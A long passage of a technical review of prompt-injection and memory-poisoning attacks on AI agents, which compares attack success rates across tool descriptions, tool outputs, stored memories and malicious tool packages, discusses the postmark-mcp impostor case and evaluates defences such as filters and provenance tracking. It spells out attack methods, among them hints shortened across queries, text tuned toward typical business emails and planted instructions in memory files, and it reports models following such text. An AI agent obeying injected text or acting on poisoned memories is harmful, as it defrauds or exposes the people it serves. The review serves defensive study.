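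However, the two figures come from different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs, and the output cases were weaker to begin with. When the same text appeared in the user's message and tools were available, the output cases succeeded against agent-trained models 26.1 percent of the time and the description cases 60.4 percent, according to Syed and Yasaei's counts. For these models, moving the text from the user's message to a tool output cut its success rate by about three-quarters, while moving it to a description cut it by about an eighth. For general models, the cuts were about three-fifths and a half, respectively. The difference between descriptions and outputs remains after accounting for these starting rates, but it is clear only for the agent-trained models.

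For the office assistant, this would make an attack by the supplier of the payment tool more likely to succeed than one by a stranger sending an email, although far fewer people can write a tool description than can send an email.

These results don't give an attack success rate for current frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the attacks were fixed English texts, each limited to a single user request. The rates also depend heavily on the cases used. Attacks on the same ten models succeeded 1.8 to 20.8 percent of the time on 379 cases from MCPTox, an existing test with more realistic tools, compared with 16 to 73 percent on Syed and Yasaei's own tool-description cases. The models ranked similarly in both tests, though the agreement is uncertain with only ten models. The results are still a reason for testers to measure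 each location separately.

### When the agent reads the text

Malicious text in a tool output can work only if the agent calls that tool. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much the timing of such text matters by adding a malicious instruction to the output of one tool at a time in 20 office tasks. Each task came with a sequence of three tools, for example to search for a file, read it and write a note. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time at the first tool call, 20 percent at the second, 10 percent at the third, and never at the fourth or fifth.

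The main reason for the fall is that the agent often finished the task before reaching the malicious text. Rashidi separates this from the model's resistance by multiplying two probabilities:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent follows it, having read it)

At the first call, the agent read the text in 18 of 20 runs and followed it in 12 of those (0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60). At the second, it read the text in seven runs and followed it in four (0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20). At the third, it also read the text in seven runs but followed it in only two (0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10). No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so the zeros for those calls mostly reflect the design of the experiment.

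Rashidi suggests that harmless earlier outputs make a late instruction seem out of place. The share of agents that followed the text does fall, but the difference between the second and third calls is two runs out of seven. Rashidi acknowledges that longer tasks may also differ in other ways. The evidence that exposure depends on the task is stronger. When the agent had to find a file and then read it, attacks in the second output succeeded in three out of four tasks.

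The office assistant searched the mailbox first, so a stranger's email would arrive when GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable. A malicious web page would arrive later, and only through the second agent.

The same attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. At the first position, Haiku answered without calling any tool in nine of 20 runs, and in the other 11 it called at least one tool but did not carry out the attack. Rashidi warns that attacks on Haiku would succeed at close to GPT-4o-mini's 60 percent rate if every task forced it to use tools. The 11 runs with tool calls are evidence against this, because if each had carried a 60 percent risk, the chance of no successes would have been less than one in 20,000.

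### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more weight than others. They create examples in which the sources conflict, such as a system prompt that requires approval for payments and an email that claims no approval is needed, and reward the response that follows the higher-ranking source. They also need examples in which the model should use outside text, because an assistant that ignored every email could not pay an emailed invoice. StruQ, a technique Chu recommends, puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction part.

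The result is a learned tendency, so it is weaker than a rule in the surrounding program. It may fail when an email is unlike anything in the training examples.

Syed and Yasaei's figures are consistent with some ranking of this kind. For both groups of models, the same text succeeded more often in the system prompt than in material from tools. It succeeded even more often in the user's message, although model makers usually rank the system prompt above the user. That doesn't prove the ranking failed, because the malicious instruction competed with the user's request when it was in the system prompt but was part of the request when it was in the user's message. A proper test would need cases in which the user openly contradicts the system prompt.

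### Filters and attackers who adapt

An input filter is a separate program that examines text before the model reads it. One kind measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and blocks text that scores too high. It catches adversarial suffixes that resemble random characters. Attackers have since developed methods that produce fluent prompts, which pass as ordinary writing. Other filters look for patterns from known attacks, so they are weakest against new ones.

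Rashidi's comparison of wordings suggests that searching for alarming words is not enough to catch attacks. At the first tool call, instructions that claimed authority succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, instructions that told the model it had entered a new operating mode succeeded in 15, and a plain request with no justification succeeded in five. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but a filter that checked only for claims of urgency or authority would have missed those five attacks.

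A filter also has to check text from the right source. Chu points out that defences built for chatbots examine the user's message, while an agent receives much of its untrusted text later, from tools. Filters that use the model's internal activity have a similar problem. Syed and Yasaei trained simple detectors on the internal activity of two models to distinguish malicious text from harmless text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the detectors were at least 87 percent accurate on text from the location they were trained on. At the deepest layer tested, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 percent when detectors trained on user messages were tested on tool descriptions, or the reverse. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. A developer could not rely on a detector trained only on malicious chat messages to screen tool descriptions.

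False alarms limit how strict a filter can be, and Chu complains that most published evaluations leave them out. Chu considers a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks impractical if it also flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour. If the office mailbox received 200 emails a day and one was malicious, that filter would hold back about 80 genuine emails a day, and someone would soon turn it off.

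Most evaluations also test a filter against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. Chu reports that defences usually perform worse when evaluators let attackers do this, and recommends publishing results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. For example, cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini in Rashidi's main experiment, with little downside. But an attacker who knew about this defence would put the malicious text in a later output, where Rashidi's attacks succeeded in five of the 20 tasks.

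### Results for recent models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026. According to a summary of its card by the company Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41 percent, down from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack in this setting. If it is the rate for a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56 percent of the time.

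Coding is also a favourable setting, and VentureBeat's figures for the older Opus 4.6 were far worse on a graphical interface. Newer models have improved on some measures but not all. Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, according to Anthropic, but it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

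TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. Syed and Yasaei found the opposite order in the models they tested, but they used the same text in both places, while a company's separate tests for chat and tools may use different text. The failure rate for outside content is the relevant one for the office assistant, because its attackers are mostly strangers sending email.

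Resistance can also fall between versions. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted both models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its safety rules, so this is not a result about injection, but both attacks work through text that the model should not follow. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested. If a model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, a low attack success rate may overstate its resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

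The model tested may not be the one that processes every prompt. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 sometimes falls back to the older Opus 4.8 as part of its cybersecurity safeguards. A firm that chose Fable 5.2 for its resistance to prompt injection would need to know when this happens and have test results for both models.

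## Memory

An injection test usually measures what a model does soon after reading malicious text. An agent with memory can save that text, or a summary of it, and act on it weeks later, perhaps after its owner has switched to another model.

### What counts as memory

Agent memory is information that an agent, or the program around it, saves in one session and can load into the context window in a later one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as three parts, *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). The store *S* persists between sessions. The write function *W* turns some of the current context into stored entries, and the retrieval function *R* takes a query and returns some of those entries.

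The contents of the context window, by contrast, disappear when the session ends, but Chu still counts the window as the first of four kinds of memory. The others are a store that the program clears after each session, a long-term store, and "procedural memory", meaning habits of tool use held in prompt templates or fine-tuned weights. Only the long-term store and procedures saved as text fit Dash and colleagues' definition.

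A reference document store, such as a folder of supplier contracts that the firm's developer uploads, can look identical to memory because the program may search both in the same way, but the agent itself writes to memory. An attacker can therefore corrupt memory just by getting the agent to read something. Corrupting the contracts folder requires getting a document into it, although a few may be enough. In one attack that Chu surveys, five malicious documents among more than 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers over 90 percent of the time.

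A model's weights also persist between sessions, but ordinary use doesn't change them. An owner can open a list of notes and delete a false one, but the weights contain no such list.

### Writing, storing and retrieving

Dash and colleagues identify four ways an entry gets written to memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may apply a standing policy in its system prompt, such as saving whatever seems important. The program may compress a long conversation and keep the summary, a step called compaction. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all four cases, the system trusts the contents of the context window, which mixes the owner's words with text from strangers. Attackers can also exploit compaction through repetition, which models tend to treat as a sign of importance. An attacker can repeat a claim across several inputs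 and make them long enough to trigger compaction.

Stored memory can be trusted only if its entries stay accurate and everyone who can write to it is honest. Many programs merge and shorten entries over time. For example, "An email claims that the caterer has a new account number" may become "the caterer's account number is" followed by the digits, which omits the warning that this was only a claim.

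When the agent searches its memory, it trusts whatever the search returns. Most searches rank entries by how close their meaning is to the current request, so a note about paying the caterer will come back whenever the owner asks to pay the caterer, whether or not the note is true.

### A note saved in March and used in May

Chu sorts attacks into four time classes by the gap between planting the attack and its harmful effect:

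- T1, instantaneous: the harm happens in the same model call that reads the malicious text.
- T2, session-persistent: the text stays in the conversation and takes effect later in the same session.
- T3, cross-session cumulative: the agent saves something in one session, and the harm happens in another.
- T4, not bounded by sessions: this class has two forms. In "drift", nobody plants anything, but the agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates one-sided experience. In the "dormant" form, a backdoor in the weights or in an installed component waits for its trigger.

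T3 attacks depend on memory. Suppose that in March a stranger posing as the caterer emails the office mailbox to say that the caterer has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The owner asks the office assistant to summarise the day's mail. The assistant summarises it accurately and saves the new number as a note. In May, the real caterer sends an invoice payable to "the usual account". The program loads the note, and the model requests a payment to the number in it. The owner sees the right name and amount, and approves the payment.

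The March log contains an email and a routine note, and the May log contains a routine payment. Chu argues that no single session holds evidence of both the planting and the harm, so a monitor that examines one session at a time will miss the attack. Chu's own example is a help-desk agent that reads a PDF containing an instruction in microscopic text. The agent saves a rule that one customer's refunds above $500 need no verification, and six weeks later it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.

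The claim that both sessions look normal is more accurate for the caterer's note than for the refund rule, because anyone who read the stored refund rule would be alarmed. In both cases the evidence exists, but in separate places. An investigator who starts from the May payment can trace it to the March email only if the note records its source.

### Planting memories through ordinary use

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user on an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves past questions with its reasoning and reuses these records as examples for similar questions. The attacker adds a hint to their questions, called an "indication prompt", that leads the agent to produce "bridging steps". These steps are plausible reasoning that connects a victim's likely question to the answer the attacker wants.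 The attacker shortens the hint over a series of queries until it is gone, leaving an innocent-looking question stored with false reasoning. The agent can then use that record as an example when another user asks a similar question.

Chu gives MINJA's injection success rate as 98.2 percent. That figure measures only how often the record is written to memory, and the attacker needs access to the agent. Giving each user a separate memory, one of the defences the paper recommends, would stop a colleague from attacking the office assistant's owner this way, but not the March email, which enters through the owner's own session.

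Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attacker who controls only a document that the user asks an assistant to read. They created 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says or recommends, and in the other 200, what it does with its tools. To develop the attack, one model wrote candidate texts and another criticised the failures until a template worked across many documents.

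The study compared two designs. In one, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep. The table gives the percentage of attempts that planted the false memory.

| Model | Speech: model writes | Speech: manager writes | Actions: model writes | Actions: manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
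| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

The separate manager did better in all 12 comparisons, although the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in three of them (the action memories for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek). It is still a weak defence on its own, because it let through at least 75 percent of the false memories about speech for four of the six models. The surrounding program also matters, since GPT-5.5's rate fell when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

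To test whether saved false memories affect later sessions, the researchers placed 400 of them among harmless ones and began new sessions without the original document. The search returned a false memory for 90 to 98 percent of related requests, compared with 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Once a related action memory was in the context window, models acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 60 percent, so its resistance lies mostly in refusing to save such memories, and a false memory that reached its store by another route would have a good chance of working. Across models, the full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded on 3 to 66 percent of related requests.

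Warnings in the system prompt gave uneven protection. GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8 percent of the false memories about speech when given a plain instruction not to form memories from outside content. An optimised wording cut Kimi K2.6's rate from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent after the attackers optimised their text against that wording. The same wording kept the rate at zero for Claude and Gemini in both tests.

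### One model, two memory designs

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark that follows an attack from one session into the next, a kind of test that Chu had found missing. It has 3,240 cases in six attack classes. They ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. "Saved" is the percentage of attempts that wrote the attacker's entry to memory, and "used" is the percentage of saved entries that affected a later session.

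| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
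| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

OpenClaw doesn't write procedures automatically, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

The March email belongs to the fourth class. Its chance of both entering memory and affecting a later session is the product of the two rates, about 0.5 percent on OpenClaw (0.083 × 0.059) and 27 percent on Hermes (0.645 × 0.421). Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the programs around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which makes it good at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw consults memory only when the model calls a search tool.

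The exact rates may not carry over to other models. The study also gave the agent email and web page content as a block of text labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

### When the false entry is already in a file

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files that the user can read and edit. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied such files in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In early trials, they had little success using malicious outside content to make the agents overwrite these files. They suggest that the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. This result is compatible with the high rates in the other studies, which mostly tested stores designed to collect facts from whatever the agent reads.

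The main experiment used files that already contained the malicious text, as might happen when a user copies someone else's instruction file. Four models received an ordinary task ten times for each of three attacks.

| Planted instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install an outdated package with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
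| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The stronger models refused the openly harmful instruction but usually installed the outdated package, which looks like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it accepted the instruction but never ran the installation, so the score isn't a sign of caution. Ten trials also leave wide margins of error. When the researchers repeated Haiku's private-key test as the first step of a longer sequence, the rate was 60 percent instead of 80.

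In those longer sequences, Gadgil and colleagues also checked whether the malicious text was still in the file at the end. Opus 4.7 never added the key-exposing code, but it left the instruction in place in all ten trials. An owner who later switched to Haiku to save money would pass the instruction on to a model that often follows it. The rate at which Haiku followed it rose from 60 percent in the first session to 100 percent in the last. The researchers attribute the increase to the code Haiku had already written, which made the same request look normal the second time. GPT-5.2 deleted the private-key instruction every time, but the researchers also saw it copy the package instruction into a more trusted file that loads at the start of every session.

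### Why polite lies pass a detector

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attack called GhostWriter in a setting very close to the office assistant's. The agent handles its user's email and calendar, and the attacker can only send messages. In the main example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker.

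The attacker can't see the memory store or the user's future requests, but can guess what the requests will look like. GhostWriter groups a public collection of business emails by topic and picks the topic closest to the request it wants to exploit. It then rewrites the malicious text *p* to raise its average similarity to the emails *q* in that topic:

Score(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*qᵢ*))

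Here *E* converts text into an embedding, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and *n* is the number of emails in the topic. The attacker's *E* doesn't have to match the agent's, and the two differed in these experiments.

Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four small or older models. About 98 percent of attempts put a false entry into memory, and the entry changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time. ExpeL, which stores examples of past task attempts instead of facts, was among the least affected, at 28 to 63 percent.

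Each scenario had a directive version, which gave orders in an official tone, and a descriptive version, which stated false facts or made polite requests. Torres and colleagues tested both with PromptArmor, a method that uses a general-purpose model to check whether a text contains a prompt injection. PromptArmor detected 85 percent of the directive texts and 6 percent of the descriptive ones. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, detected none of either kind.

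Torres and colleagues observed that the model behind PromptArmor reacted to authoritative language. A more basic problem is that this kind of detector looks for attempts to give the agent orders, and the March email contains none. The order comes in May, when the owner asks the assistant to pay. Honest suppliers also change banks and write to say so, so a detector could catch the email in March only if it had the caterer's real account number.

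Dash and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap when they ran PromptArmor with a larger model. This version detected 84 percent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, and 43 percent of attacks without them. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks nearly closed its gap, but it then caught fewer than half of the attacks of each kind.

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each candidate memory before saving it. The middle of its three settings does not assess facts as well as commands correctly. It calculates vulnerability as type × (1 − origin) and rejects a memory that scores 0.6 or above. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so even if it comes from an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The memory must also score above 0.4 for usefulness, calculated as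 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust, but an essential detail scores 0.6 even with no trust. The caterer's false account number would therefore pass both tests if the scoring model classified it as contact information.

The strictest setting checks directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour. It admitted about 15 percent of the false memories with three of the models, but 77 percent with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval reduced overall attack success to below 12 percent for those three models and to 20 percent for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. None of these tests used attackers who knew about the defence.

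### Tracking where a memory came from

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a defence that records each memory entry's provenance and limits how the agent can act on that entry, without trying to judge whether it is true.

Each entry contains its content, its writer, the time of writing, a trust level, and fingerprints of the source data and of the context at that time. It also lists its "parents", the earlier entries that may have influenced it. The writer, which may be the user, the agent or a tool, signs the whole record with a private key, so any later change makes the signature invalid. The program also adds each entry to a log that only grows. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record there.

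When the program retrieves a memory entry, it verifies the signature and the log record and drops the entry if either check fails. It then attaches the trust level to the text that the model will read. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a separate gate checks the memories that supplied the details of the request. If any of them derives from an outside source, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user or substitute a value from a trusted source.

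The signature alone would not stop the May payment, because the assistant really did write the note. The list of parents is what exposes it. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents *p* that strongly influenced it:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry, and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. The March email has level 3, so the note made from it and any later summary of that note also have level 3, provided each weight is above τ.

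In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. In a test with live models, similar to the caterer's case, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document into memory in the first session and retrieved only the summary in the second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unsafe tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage neither did, but with so few trials the 95 percent confidence intervals for their rates extend to 16 and 28 percent respectively. A third model, GPT-5.2, never made the call with or without a defence.

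The checks add little delay. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and verifying and labelling eight entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while a single call to a large model takes hundreds. These figures exclude the time spent estimating weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1 and adds no time, but it labels some entries as untrusted even though the outside text barely influenced them. A more selective method uses a second model as a judge, which adds a model call to every write.

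Ouyang and Hou also show how an attack can get through. If the assistant saves the note without listing the email as a parent, the rule finds no untrusted ancestor and treats the note as trusted. The same happens if the judge gives the email a weight of 0.2 when τ is 0.3. Repeated summarising can also remove the external label. If the judge's weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30 percent at each step, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which is below τ. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent. This prevents the first failure, but it also blocks instructions the owner saved herself, unless she confirms them again.

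Provenance also can't distinguish a true email from a false one. If the caterer's real account number first arrived by email, it has the same external label as the stranger's, and a gate that refused every payment based on outside text would make the assistant useless for paying invoices. Ouyang and Hou instead specify which sources may supply each detail of an action. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and completed nine of the tasks, while a gate that rejected any request with untrusted text nearby completed none.

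For the office assistant, such a rule could allow only the firm's contact list to supply an account number. In May, the gate would trace the note to an email, look up the caterer in the list and pay the account listed there. If the caterer were missing from the list, the gate would block the payment, and the owner would have to phone the caterer. But if a bookkeeper had believed the same email in March and typed the new number into the contact list, every signature would be valid and the money would go to the stranger.

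## Tools

In the fraud that began with the March email, the payment tool worked as designed and sent the money to the account number in the request. An attack can also start with a tool. Frameworks often put tools in a single layer, but an attacker can get in through four places: the description the model reads before choosing a tool, the code that runs when the model calls it, the output the model reads afterwards, and the marketplace the tool came from.

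| Point of attack | What the agent or its owner trusts | What goes wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The text accurately explains the tool | Text about one tool changes how the model uses another | Inspect descriptions, block later changes and check the details of each call |
| Output | The result reports facts | The result contains instructions or false facts | Mark it as outside data and check actions based on it |
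| Code | The program does only what its description states | The program steals or damages data | Sandboxing and narrow permissions |
| Marketplace | The package comes from the named supplier and stays harmless | An impostor publishes it, or an update adds malicious code | Verify the publisher and review each new version |

### Instructions in a tool description

An agent's program usually loads the descriptions of all connected tools before the user types anything. A supplier can therefore give the model instructions through a tool's description, even if the model never calls the tool. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

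Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large test of attacks that use malicious tool descriptions, from 353 genuine tools on 45 real MCP servers. They count 1,348 test cases, while Syed and Yasaei count 1,312. In each case, the model received a server's genuine tools, one extra tool with a malicious description, and a harmless user request. The attack counted as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do the harm.

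Across 20 model configurations, the attacks' average success rate was 36.5 percent, ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7 percent of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated harmful call succeeded 36.7 percent of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7 percent when the tool's description was presented as a background rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder to notice because the call still matches the request. The account number in the office assistant's payments is one such detail.

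Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3 percent. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious text. In another 18.9 percent of failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack, but if the tool's code were also malicious, that call would be enough for the attack to succeed.

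Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B from 23.7 to 58.5 percent. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was harder to attack than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was harder than the 32-billion one.

They also moved malicious texts from InjecAgent, an older test of tool outputs, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these texts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for malicious texts written specifically as descriptions. A command in a tool output is often the last thing the model has read, whereas a description sits among many others and has to specify when it applies. A good score on malicious outputs therefore doesn't show that a model resists malicious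 descriptions.

*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of attacks, sorting 17 types into four surfaces: the host (the application a person uses), the client (the host's connection to one server), the protocol that carries messages between client and server, and the server that offers the tools. The February 2026 version ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on the code editor Cursor. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

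| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool whose name imitates another's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool that changes after the user approves it | 93.3 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Direct prompt injection | 0 | 26.7 | 100 |
| Escape from a sandbox | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Opus 4.5 refused every direct injection but followed the poisoned description every time. The 100 percent figures show only that the prepared examples work reliably. MCPTox attacks succeeded far less often on the ten models that Syed and Yasaei tested. The zero for OpenAI is weak evidence of resistance, because GPT-4.1 didn't explicitly refuse any of those 15 attempts, which failed for some other reason.

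Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two tests, so the rates may be out of date. MCPSafetyBench, a newer benchmark that Chu surveys, tests six commercial agents against 14 attack types.

### Instructions and false facts in an output

The program can check the format of a tool's output before the model reads it, for example by confirming that an amount is a number. But many outputs include free text. In Chu's help-desk example, a malicious remark arrives in the notes field of a billing record, where any text is valid.

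Marking tool output as outside data helps against instructions embedded in it but, like provenance labels on memories, doesn't help distinguish a true account number from a false one. A rule restricting the resulting action is more dependable. Chu gives the example of banning email to any address that was not in the user's contact list at the start. The surrounding program can enforce this rule regardless of what information the model is acting on.

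A malicious tool can also contaminate the outputs of other tools through their shared context. Chu cites a study of this attack that found a vulnerability rate of 75 percent in agents built with two popular toolkits. Labelling outputs by supplier would not be enough to stop the attack, because the malicious text could appear under a trusted supplier's name.

### Code with the agent's privileges

When an agent calls a tool, the model can't monitor the code that runs before the output comes back. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what malicious code can do at this point. A tool's code usually has no access to the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them to it. But if the code runs on the user's computer, it inherits the agent's access to files, which may include memory, private documents and passwords.

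Hu and colleagues list 13 malicious behaviours, including sending files to an outsider, inserting false records into memory, encrypting data and monopolising the processor. Such code in the office assistant's calendar tool could plant the caterer's false account number in the assistant's memory without anyone emailing it. MemLineage would reject the planted note because it would lack a valid signature, unless the code could also read the signing key.

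The researchers had coding models write 100 malicious tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. An automatic checker ran every candidate and rejected any that failed or too closely resembled an earlier one. The researchers then inserted this code into 5,727 real tools to make "trojans", which do their advertised job while also causing harm. The coding models' safety training did not prevent this. With four commercial models, each working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents, so an attacker can cheaply produce new variants that match no known sample.

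Scanners did badly. The table averages Hu and colleagues' results over the 13 behaviours, with false alarms counted over 1,147 collections of harmless tools.

| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Trojans missed | Harmless collections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (general antivirus service) | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit (finds insecure code) | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Tencent A.I.G (made for agent tools) | 59% | 63% | 38% |
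| Cisco MCP Scanner (made for agent tools) | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Six scanners combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner flags a tool if any of the six does. Its overall accuracy was 81.4 percent. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86 percent, because about 86 percent of the test items were malicious. In a marketplace with 990 harmless packages and ten trojans, the combined scanner would flag about nine of the trojans and 650 of the harmless packages.

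Cisco's scanner is more practical as a first filter because it raises few false alarms. It caught 80 percent of the trojans that sent files to an outsider but none of those that inserted false records into a database. A clean result is therefore no evidence that a tool does not alter the agent's memory.

Chu cites a preliminary survey of open-source MCP servers in which 43 percent had a flaw that let attackers run their own commands through a tool's inputs. An honest developer can introduce such a flaw by mistake, and verifying the developer's identity would not reveal it.

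### The Postmark impostor

Most users never read a tool's code. They choose it from a marketplace by its name, description and record. Hu and colleagues counted more than 20,000 tools on one such site, mcp.so, about a year after its launch. They also cite a study that found malicious tools to be rare in practice. Chu reports a separate study that identified 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries.

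A software package's good record can mislead its users. In September 2025, Postmark, a company that sends email for other firms' software, announced that someone had impersonated it on npm, a public registry of software packages. The impostor's package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark's service. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server. Postmark had never published its own MCP server on npm, so users there had no official package to compare with the fake.

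Koi Security, which discovered the theft, reported that the earlier versions worked perfectly and that the attacker needed to add only one line. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. Snyk's advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), followed on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove installed copies.

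It is unclear how many emails the malicious MCP server stole. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports more than 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 in total. Koi Security wrote of thousands of stolen emails. Neither download figure can confirm this, because a user may download a package several times or never use it.

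Chu presents the incident as tool poisoning by a compromised server, but Postmark and Koi Security describe an impostor's package with malicious code, and Snyk classifies it the same way. The difference matters for defence because nobody needed to alter the tool's description or mislead the model. An agent could correctly request an email to the right person, and the code would then add the extra recipient. Even the contact-list rule would have allowed that request if the program applied it before the tool ran.

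### Does every tool attack have one cause?

Chu attributes every surveyed attack on the tool layer to principal trust inversion, which means treating outside content as authoritative. Programs make this mistake when they put tool outputs into the context window without marking them as untrusted. Chu concludes that any defence without such marking addresses only symptoms.

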